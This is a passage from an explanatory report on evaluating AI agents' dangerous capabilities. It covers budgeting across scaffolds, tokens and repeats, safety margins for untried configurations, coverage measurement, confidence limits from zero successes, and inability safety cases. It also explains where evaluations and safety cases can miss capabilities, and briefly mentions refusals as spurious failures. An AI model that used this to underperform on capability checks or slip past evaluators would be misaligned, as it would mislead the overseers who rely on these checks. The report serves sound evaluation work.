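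But the two plans may differ in cost because good configurations often use more tokens. With one of the search programs, Luo and colleagues' method used 52% as many runs as full testing but 65% as many tokens. Evaluators should therefore set the budget in money or tokens.

### Longer runs compete for the same money

The evaluator could also spend the money on longer runs. If the token budget is too small, more tasks and repeats only give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low.

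AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found, in a larger set of results from 71 cyber tasks, that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI later estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

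These long runs cost AISI about $10 each on average. Testing one configuration on 71 tasks with five repeats would therefore cost about $3,550, and $10,000 would not quite cover three configurations. The same money would cover 15 at HAL's average price. The comparison is rough because HAL's tasks are different, but longer runs can quickly use up the money for testing other scaffolds.

Whether the longer runs are worth it depends on the tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points by raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million, so a second scaffold would probably have been a better use of the money. They measured how fast a score was still rising at the limit L as

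g = (score at L − score at L/2) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives points per tenfold increase in tokens. If an agent scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, g is about 10, well above the 1 point that they treated as weak growth. An evaluator can calculate this from a few long pilot runs before deciding how to spend the rest.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for judging whether an attack is economical. That budget may be too small for finding the upper limit of an agent's capabilities, since the agent may solve the hardest tasks only with a larger one.

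Evaluators can also choose whether to spend the same number of tokens on one long run or several shorter ones. On Terminal-Bench, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts, counted as a success if any one succeeded, scored 72.0% on average, compared with 65.7% for one long attempt. But the short attempts scored higher only once the total reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the tokens. All of these runs used the same basic scaffold, so the results don't show how the choice would change with a different scaffold.

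### Which split for which purpose

| Purpose | Configurations | Tasks | Repeats | Token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank models | The same three or more scaffolds for every model | A moderate number, from several benchmarks if the claim is broad | One, after a small pilot with two or three | The same for every model, and large enough that scores have nearly levelled off |
| Check an agent before using it | The one that people will use | As many realistic tasks as possible | About five, and more where an occasional failure would be serious | The one it will have in use |
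| Find an upper limit | Many at first, then the best few | The same tasks for all, always including the hardest decisive ones | One at first, then 20 or more for the winner | As large as the evaluator can afford, until more tokens stop unlocking new tasks |

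## How can an assessment allow for configurations nobody has tried?

However well an evaluator divides the budget, someone may later build a stronger configuration than any tested. McFadyen and colleagues describe even the scores from their very long runs as a conservative lower bound, because their setup was deliberately simple. An evaluator can allow for this by adding a *safety margin* to the measured capability to cover improvements the evaluation didn't find. There are several ways to estimate how large the margin should be, but none is reliable yet, and scaffolds keep improving after the test.

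### Measure, adjust, then compare

METR described the procedure in an example protocol in March 2024. The evaluator first improves the agent on development tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks and combines the results into one score. The evaluator then raises the score to allow for further elicitation before comparing it with the threshold for taking precautions. METR expected later gains because the developer might keep improving the agent before the next evaluation, and outsiders might improve it too, particularly if they stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

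The protocol's score is a time horizon, calculated differently from METR's later one. It sorts tasks into levels, and tasks at each level take a person about four times as long as those at the level below. If L is the sum of the agent's success rates over all the levels, the horizon in hours is

H = 4ᴸ / 60.

An agent that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none above them, has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Adding half a level to L doubles the horizon.

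Suppose the threshold is 8 hours and an agent's measured horizon is 5 hours. Without a margin, the model passes as safe. If the evaluator thinks outsiders could add a quarter of a level, the adjusted horizon is about 7 hours and the model still passes. With a margin of half a level, it is 10 hours and the developer has to take precautions. The choice between those two margins decides the outcome here, but it would make no difference for a model with a horizon of 1 hour or 20 hours.

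METR didn't think crossing a threshold should always lead to expensive precautions. Since the test is only an early warning, the developer could pause and run a more thorough one. But METR worried that a developer under commercial pressure could design the second test to get the result it wanted.

An evaluator can also allow for untried configurations by setting a lower pass mark. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this a safety buffer and give Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

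### Correcting known faults first

Some failures need no margin because the evaluator can see how to fix them. METR's elicitation guidelines, published with the protocol, call these spurious failures. Examples include refusing a task, giving up with most of the token budget left, and missing an instruction because the scaffold cut it off. The evaluator can fix the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A failure still counts if the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea and work on the development tasks hasn't helped.

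Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and fails another 12 for spurious reasons. Its corrected score is 52%, and the margin for untried configurations is added to that. An evaluator who bases the margin on past improvements should check what produced them. If they came mostly from fixing refusals and formatting errors, the margin would count gains that the corrected score already includes.

METR described the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. The guidelines end with the evaluators declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically and that they believe the margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, and someone later compares the projected capability with what agents achieve. I think a record of such comparisons would be the best basis for setting future margins.

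### Gains measured as training compute

Davidson and colleagues compared very different improvements on a single scale, the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to perform as well without the improvement. For example, GPT-3.5 in an agent scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 without a scaffold on short programming problems. They estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the scaffold's gain was more than ten. Most of the improvements they surveyed had gains above five, and many had gains above twenty.

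These figures date from 2023 and are a poor guide to agents. No amount of extra training would let a model without a scaffold match an agent that can run commands, so the ratio has no meaning there. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that the combined gain from two improvements on the same task is smaller than the product of their separate gains.

AISI's claim that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute is probably not independent evidence. AISI cites unnamed "research" for the range, and the numbers match those in Davidson and colleagues' survey. If they come from that survey, five and twenty are not the minimum and maximum, since many of the gains it covers exceeded twentyfold.

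In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that training models to reason and letting them think for longer together gave about a tenfold gain, with results ranging from 1 to 100 times. The two contributed about equally in the Claude models it examined. Outside users with ordinary access to a model can pay for longer thinking but usually can't repeat the training, so a margin for them should include only part of this gain.

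The evaluator has to convert any of these figures back into a score before using it. Suppose a model scores 35% on a benchmark where each tenfold increase in training compute has added 15 points, and the threshold is 50%. A fivefold gain adds 15 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 10 points, which leaves the model below the threshold at 45%. A twentyfold gain adds about 20 points, which raises it to 55%. AISI's range would therefore support either decision.

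The evaluator could instead look at how much scaffolds have changed scores in the past. Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. The range for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 combined was only 73.2% to 77.6%. The newer models had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain all of the narrowing, because the effect on the odds of success also shrank. The odds with the best scaffold were 2.3 times those with the worst for the older model, and 1.3 times for the newer ones.

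A 20-point margin based on the older model would have been much too large for the newer ones, while a margin of 4 or 5 points based on the newer ones would have been far too small for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench, where Codex added 44 points. Assessors should therefore base a margin on results from several models, on tasks similar to the ones being assessed.

### How forecasts of better elicitation turned out

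Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted what the best agents would score in January 2026 with low and with high elicitation. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score. The low forecast used only results from simple scaffolds. The high forecast added the best results on public leaderboards, so the gap between the two forecasts estimates what better elicitation adds.

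Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores as of the end of 2025. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research problems on which human experts score 1. The 2025 result covers five of them.

| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
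| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

Pimpale and colleagues' high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was fairly close, but their low forecast was far off. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard that runs most models in the minimal mini-SWE-agent, lists two models from November 2025 at 76.4%, which is 22 points above the low forecast. Those scores are less than 5 points below the best score from any scaffold, whereas the predicted gap was 33 points. Pimpale and colleagues also didn't expect a simple scaffold to reach 90% until January 2028, but Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by September 2026. A margin equal to their predicted gap would have been about seven times too large, because newer models needed much less help from the scaffold.

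Even the high-elicitation forecast for Cybench, a security benchmark, was 16 points too low. The predicted gap between low and high elicitation was only 11 points, which Pimpale and colleagues say is likely because far less effort had gone into improving agents on Cybench than on SWE-bench. When few people have tried to improve a score, a small gap between scaffolds is weak evidence that little improvement is possible. This matters for dangerous capabilities, since fewer people publish scaffolds for them. In a survey of 421 people forecasting without a formula, the median prediction for Cybench was also too low, at 62%.

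Some of these errors came from the models rather than from elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out recent gains from longer reasoning. Their forecasts also follow the best model at each date, whereas a safety margin has to cover how much a single unchanged model's performance could improve.

### Counting tasks solved only once

The evaluator's own results may also hold clues about what the test missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. So do software testers who use fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random inputs, and want to know whether more inputs would reveal new behaviour. Both can use the Good–Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

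chance that the next observation is new ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Evaluators could adapt the rule to agents by treating each success as an observation and each task as a kind, though no evaluator appears to have published such an estimate. If an agent has 200 recorded successes, and six of them are on tasks it solved only once, the chance that its next success is on a task it hasn't yet solved is about 6/200, or 3%.

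To see why, imagine removing one of the 200 successes at random. Its task would then look unsolved only if the agent had solved it just once, which is true for six of the 200 successes. The rule assumes that the next success has about the same chance, six in 200, of being on a task the agent hasn't yet solved.

If the 200 successes came from five attempts at each of 100 tasks, another attempt at every task should produce about 40 successes, of which about 3%, or roughly one, would be on a newly solved task. More repeats would therefore reveal little. If 60 of the 200 successes had been on tasks solved only once, another round would add about 12 newly solved tasks, and the evaluator should keep going. However, the estimate doesn't identify which tasks would be newly solved, and one decisive attack may matter more than the other 99 tasks together.

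The rule works only if later attempts resemble earlier ones, and a new kind of scaffold breaks that assumption. *ReCreate* (2026) tested one model in five scaffolds on a set of software issues. The model solved 147 issues in the best scaffold and 184 in at least one of the five, but only 52 in all five. An evaluator who had repeated the best scaffold until almost nothing new appeared could still have missed many of the 37 issues that the model solved only in other scaffolds. Some of the differences may be due to chance, but *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) also found that scaffolds correct partly different errors. Its top scaffolds together corrected 97% of the mistakes that a model made without a scaffold, more than any single scaffold did.

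An evaluator can partly allow for untried configurations by counting scaffolds instead of attempts. Suppose five scaffolds have each run on the same tasks, and 30 tasks were each solved by only one scaffold. On average, each scaffold solved six tasks that no other did, so a sixth scaffold might add about six more. But this treats the sixth scaffold as another random pick from the same collection. If all five are variations on a simple loop, the estimate can't account for what the first scaffold with a planner would add. The estimate is therefore best used as a minimum. A high estimate shows that the search is unfinished, but a low one shows only that more scaffolds of the same kind would add little.

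### How an assessment ages

A model's measured capability can rise without any change to the model. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits for its version of SWE-bench Verified and retested important models. Their scores improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, whose main graph now leaves out the older results. Anyone who had treated the older scores as an upper limit would have been wrong within months.

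AISI calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time. METR's sample framework for developers, which draws mainly on the European Commission's code, shows what could trigger them. It calls for a quick evaluation at points such as these:

- each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods)
- after each stage of further training
- before the model gets new tools or more teams get access to it
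- when it shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

A full assessment takes place before release, and again whenever the model's capabilities, its configurations or the assumptions behind the risk decision change materially. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are scheduled by date instead.

Most of the retest triggers in METR's sample depend on something the developer does, such as training the model further or granting new access, so they wouldn't apply if someone else published a better scaffold. The clause on material changes could still apply, but only if someone notices the scaffold and tries it. An evaluator could make the trigger more definite by tying it to the margin. With a margin of 10 points, for example, a new public scaffold that raised the model's score on similar tasks by 5 points would prompt a retest, because it would use up half the margin.

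Regular retesting also lets the evaluator use a smaller margin. If elicitation adds g points a month, the evaluator retests every T months and the developer needs d months to respond, the margin has to cover

g × (T + d).

At 2 points of improvement a month, with a retest every six months and one month to respond, the buffer needs to be 14 points. Testing every three months would reduce it to 8. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and can stop dangerous improvements. This all assumes the developer can act on a bad result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

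Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, or a closed one after someone has stolen it. Retesting can still warn defenders and inform the next release, but it can't bring the model back below the threshold. The margin at release therefore has to cover every improvement, including further training, for as long as the model remains useful to an attacker. At 2 points a month, three years of improvement would add 72 points. Gains would probably slow well before then, but nobody knows when. In a write-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how quickly improvements accumulate around an unchanged model and concluded that the existing data were insufficient.

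## When can an evaluator claim to have covered the configurations?

A safety margin allows for untested configurations, but the evaluator also has to state which configurations it tested and how far the results generalize. An evaluator can show that it tested every configuration on a list, or every pair of settings from a list, but not that every other configuration would fail. The table lists the possible claims from weakest to strongest.

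| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can testing show it? |
|---|---|---|
| We ran these configurations | A full description of each one, with logs | Yes |
| We ran every combination of any t factors on this list | The factors, their levels and a count of the combinations run | Yes, but the choice of list needs an argument |
| A search of this size found nothing better | The designs tried, the designer, the cost, the stopping rule and held-out scores | Yes, for that search |
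| No actor of this kind could do better | All of the above, plus evidence about the actor's money, skill and time, and a safety margin | Only in part |
| No configuration could do it | A reason that holds for every possible design | No |

To make a claim about an actor, the evaluator has to argue that its team searched at least as well as that actor would. The evaluator can test part of this by recruiting people with similar skills and giving them the same budget.

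Taken literally, the claim that no configuration could succeed is false for almost any feasible task. A configuration includes the scaffold's code and any helper models, so someone could write the solution into the scaffold or add a stronger model. To defend the claim, an evaluator would first have to limit what the scaffold may contribute, and then give a reason, beyond the results of more runs, why every remaining design must fail.

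### Measuring the coverage of tests already run

Evaluators often have results from configurations that they chose for other reasons. *Combinatorial coverage measurement* scores an existing set of tests by counting which combinations of settings it includes. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, illustrate it with four tests of four on/off factors. Here are their tests with agent features as the factors:

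| Test | Planner | Browser | Notes file | Helper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | off | on |
| 4 | off | on | on | on |

The four factors form six pairs, each with four combinations of levels, for a total of 24. The tests include 19 of these combinations, so the 2-way coverage is 79%. The five missing combinations include the planner with the browser. A stricter measure counts only the pairs of factors for which all four combinations were tested. Two of the six pairs qualify, or 33%, so an evaluator has to state which measure it used. Adding three tests to the existing four would bring both figures to 100%.

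The method came from work on spacecraft software. Engineers had written more than 7,000 tests for a system with 82 variables, without aiming for any particular coverage of combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) lists the results for this system and others whose testers also used conventional methods:

| System | Pairs | Triples | Four-way | Five-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% | 54% |
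| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% |
| Data analytics (lowest of six) | 12% | 1% | not reported | not reported |

Even the spacecraft tests missed a third of the four-way combinations. Running many tests is therefore poor evidence of high coverage unless someone counts the combinations the tests covered.

### How much of the leaderboard's grid has anyone run?

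The same count works for agent leaderboards. Hardy and colleagues list how many models, scaffolds and model-scaffold pairs appear in the HAL data. On GAIA, 21 models and two scaffolds make 42 possible pairs, and HAL has results for 34 (81%). On CORE-Bench Hard, 34 models and three scaffolds make 102 possible pairs, and HAL has results for 56 (55%). Across all nine benchmarks, HAL has results for 287 of 438 possible pairs (66%).

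The missing pairs are probably not a random sample. Hardy and colleagues attribute the gaps to the expense of agent evaluations, and the HAL team left Claude Opus 4.1 off the web-browsing benchmark for that reason. If the gaps fall mainly on expensive models, the percentages understate how much the gaps matter to someone looking for the upper limit of capability.

High coverage doesn't make a benchmark's rankings reliable either. Online-Mind2Web has the highest coverage of the nine benchmarks, at 88%, but the least reliable ranking of models. CORE-Bench Hard has one of the lowest coverage figures and the most reliable ranking.

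### Coverage depends on the list

Evaluators measure coverage only against the factors and levels that someone has listed. If a third scaffold for GAIA came out, HAL's coverage would fall from 81% to 54% (34 of 63) without any change in its results. Coverage also depends on how evaluators define each factor. Hardy and colleagues treat GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models. If they counted effort as a separate factor, the list would include every model at every effort level, many of which HAL has not run.

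The nine-row covering array for the four-factor example includes all 54 pairs of settings, so its 2-way coverage is 100%. But the report began with ten factors, and the array holds the other six at one level each. Ten factors with three levels each have 405 pairs, and the nine rows include 141 of them, or 35%. Running all 81 configurations of the four factors would leave this figure at 35%, because the other six would still be fixed.

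An evaluator can therefore raise its coverage by shortening the list. To guard against this, it should write the list before testing, include the factors it decided to hold fixed, and give its reasons for fixing them.

### What zero successes can establish

Suppose that one configuration fails all of its 500 runs. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

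p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For 500 runs, the limit is about 0.6%. The rule of three gives almost the same answer with the formula 3/N, where N is the number of runs. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. Researchers in other fields report the limit alongside a result of zero. *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, gives a limit of 9.5% for no successes in 30 trials and does not call the result evidence of impossibility.

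In the example, the 500 runs are five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the 0.6% limit applies to the average success rate over those tasks. Each task has only five attempts, so the limit for any single task is 45%. The limit is also higher for new tasks. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of a larger collection, up to 3% of that collection could be tasks that the agent solves every time.

If all nine rows of the array fail every run, the 0.6% limit also applies to the best of the nine, because a row with a higher success rate would probably have succeeded at least once. The limit does not apply to the other 72 configurations, and one of them could succeed every time.

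The formula also applies to people. If an evaluator recruits ten teams to represent a kind of attacker and none succeeds, as many as 26% of similar teams might still succeed.

The weight of a failure depends on how likely the configuration was to reveal the capability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how often a test procedure produces a harmful result when the model is dangerous and when it is acceptable. Suppose those rates are 90% and 10%. One failure to produce harm then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

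(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9.

With a weak scaffold, the rates might be 15% and 10%, and a failure would lower the odds by only about 6%. Repeating the test wouldn't help much if the same missing tool stopped every run. Kaur therefore attributes a measured rate to the combination of model, elicitation procedure and scoring rule.

### From test results to "cannot"

Developers can use a system's failures on capability tests as evidence in a *safety case*, a document that sets out why the system is safe enough for a particular use. An *inability* safety case rests on the claim that the system couldn't cause the harm in question even without safeguards.

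*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. Its main example is a model that might help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as skilfully as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators test the model on tasks that stand in for this work, such as Cybench exercises. The table shows each step of the argument, from test result to conclusion, and how a missing configuration affects it.

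| Step | Claim | Effect of a missing configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The model scored no higher than an apprentice in this set-up | None, since the result is still true |
| Elicitation | The evaluators brought out as much capability as the risk requires | **Defeats the claim** if a better scaffold, tool or training set would have raised the score |
| Set-ups | The set-ups tested represent how an attacker would use the model | **Defeats the claim** if, for example, people only chatted with the model and an attacker could build an agent |
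| Tasks | Failure on these tasks means failure in real attacks | **Defeats the claim** if real attackers can use tools that the tasks ruled out |
| Risk | The model can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Fails if any claim above it fails |
| Conclusion | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Fails if any claim above it fails |

For the most demanding risks, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving prompts, scaffolds and training until they see no more spurious failures and the gains diminish. They also suggest watching public leaderboards for new techniques, but acknowledge that this can't fully account for some attackers keeping their improvements secret or for a government that may have private training data. They therefore propose setting the capability threshold low enough that some later improvement wouldn't make the model dangerous. They say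 it is an open problem how many evaluation set-ups are enough.

The template also recommends starting with the least sophisticated attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning works for tasks but not for configurations, because a non-expert's agent may fail at a task that a skilled group's agent, built around the same model, would complete. The template partly accounts for this by calling for more thorough elicitation for more sophisticated attackers.

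Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, asked 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert, how likely each objection was to hold. The averages were 62% for the objection about limited knowledge of attackers' improvements and 73% for the one about private data. These are rough guesses from a weak model, but the arithmetic of combining claims doesn't depend on them. If a part of the case has seven independent components that must all hold, 95% confidence in the whole part requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole part falls to about 70%. Reaching 99.3% confidence that no relevant configuration is missing would be very hard.

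Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give a reason to look for evidence beyond tests. They argue that current AI safety cases treat a system as safe because the developer found no problem before release. Aircraft makers rely mainly on design decisions throughout development, and testing is one step among many. An AI developer might similarly change the training so that the model learns less about weapons. This kind of evidence doesn't depend on having tried the right scaffold, although someone could still train the knowledge back into a stolen or open-weight model.

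Later templates keep the inability argument as one case among several. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) links claims to live measurements, which could show when a new scaffold's results undermine an old claim. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* set out the argument in 2024 for some of the systems of that time. Its cyber tests would probably no longer show inability in the strongest models, since the best score on Cybench had reached 82% by the end of 2025. The template's structure remains useful for weaker models and for other dangers.

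### What to disclose

Other people can check a coverage claim only if they know what each configuration was. Zhang and colleagues, in their May 2026 paper on undisclosed harnesses, propose a "Harness Card" with seven parts:

| Part | Minimum disclosure includes |
|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time limits, maximum steps |
| Tools | Tool list, how the scaffold describes tools and reports errors |
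| Context | Maximum length, summarising, retrieval, lasting memory |
| Scheduling | The agent loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation |
| Observability | Logs, saved states, whether others can audit failures |
| Verification | Checks on outputs, self-checking, final validation |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, points that need human approval |

The card for one of their own scaffolds records limits of 50 steps, 120 seconds per step, 32,000 tokens of context and three retries after a tool failure. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) would also record any changes made during a run, which matters for agents that rewrite their own tools.

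Zhang and colleagues justify the card partly by arguing that, on long tasks, scaffolds often affect scores more than models of similar ability do. In their experiment, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Other studies find a smaller effect. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran all 25 combinations of five models and five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The paper also proves that the interaction adds equally to both variances Zhang and colleagues compare, so a ratio above 1 shows only that the scaffolds' average scores differed more than the models' did.

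Coding benchmarks fall in between. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a software-repair benchmark on which the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *How good is your harness?* found the two about equally important on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Vats and Golev found gaps of at most 8 points between scaffolds. These results undermine any general rule that the scaffold matters more than the model. The case for disclosing the scaffold still holds, because readers who don't know which one was used can't tell how much it mattered in a particular test.

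Disclosing one scaffold isn't enough if the evaluator chose it for its result. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem open. A company that wants a high ranking might report only its best scaffold, while one that wants to show inability might report only a weak one. Evaluators should therefore also publish:

- every factor and level they considered, including those they held fixed
- every configuration they ran, including the ones they abandoned
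- combinations they excluded, and whether each was impossible or just too expensive
- the number of tasks, runs and tokens for each configuration, with crashes counted separately from failures.

Current practice falls well short of this. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers on disclosure, and agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. Part of the gap arose because only the agent papers had a scaffold to describe. The paper found omissions but no false statements, and recommends that evaluation software produce the disclosures automatically. Some details of a scaffold for cyberattacks would be dangerous to publish, but an independent reviewer could check those in private.

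### A coverage statement for the example

Suppose the evaluator ran the nine-row array on 100 security tasks, with five attempts at each, and every run failed. It could publish this statement:

> We tested the October 2026 version of the model on 100 security tasks, in 9 of the 81 configurations (11%) formed by three scaffolds, three tool sets, three token budgets and three helper-model settings. The nine include all 54 pairs of settings and 36 of the 108 triples (33%). We made five attempts at each task in each configuration, for 500 runs per configuration and 4,500 in total, and none succeeded. With 95% confidence, the average success rate on these tasks is below 0.6% in every configuration we ran. For a single task in a single configuration, the upper limit is 45%. We held the model version, reasoning effort, prompts, memory handling and number of attempts fixed, and switched safeguards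 off. We did not train the model further or search for better scaffolds, and we have no results for the other 72 configurations. We do not claim that the model cannot do these tasks, or that a skilled attacker would fail. We have published a description of each configuration and given the logs to an independent reviewer.

Running the other 72 configurations would take 36,000 more runs and cost about $66,000 at HAL's average price. If those runs failed too, the evaluator could extend the 0.6% limit to all 81 configurations, but it couldn't make a claim about a fourth scaffold without adding a search and reporting its size. To use the result in a safety case, the evaluator would also have to name the attacker and explain why that attacker couldn't search better.
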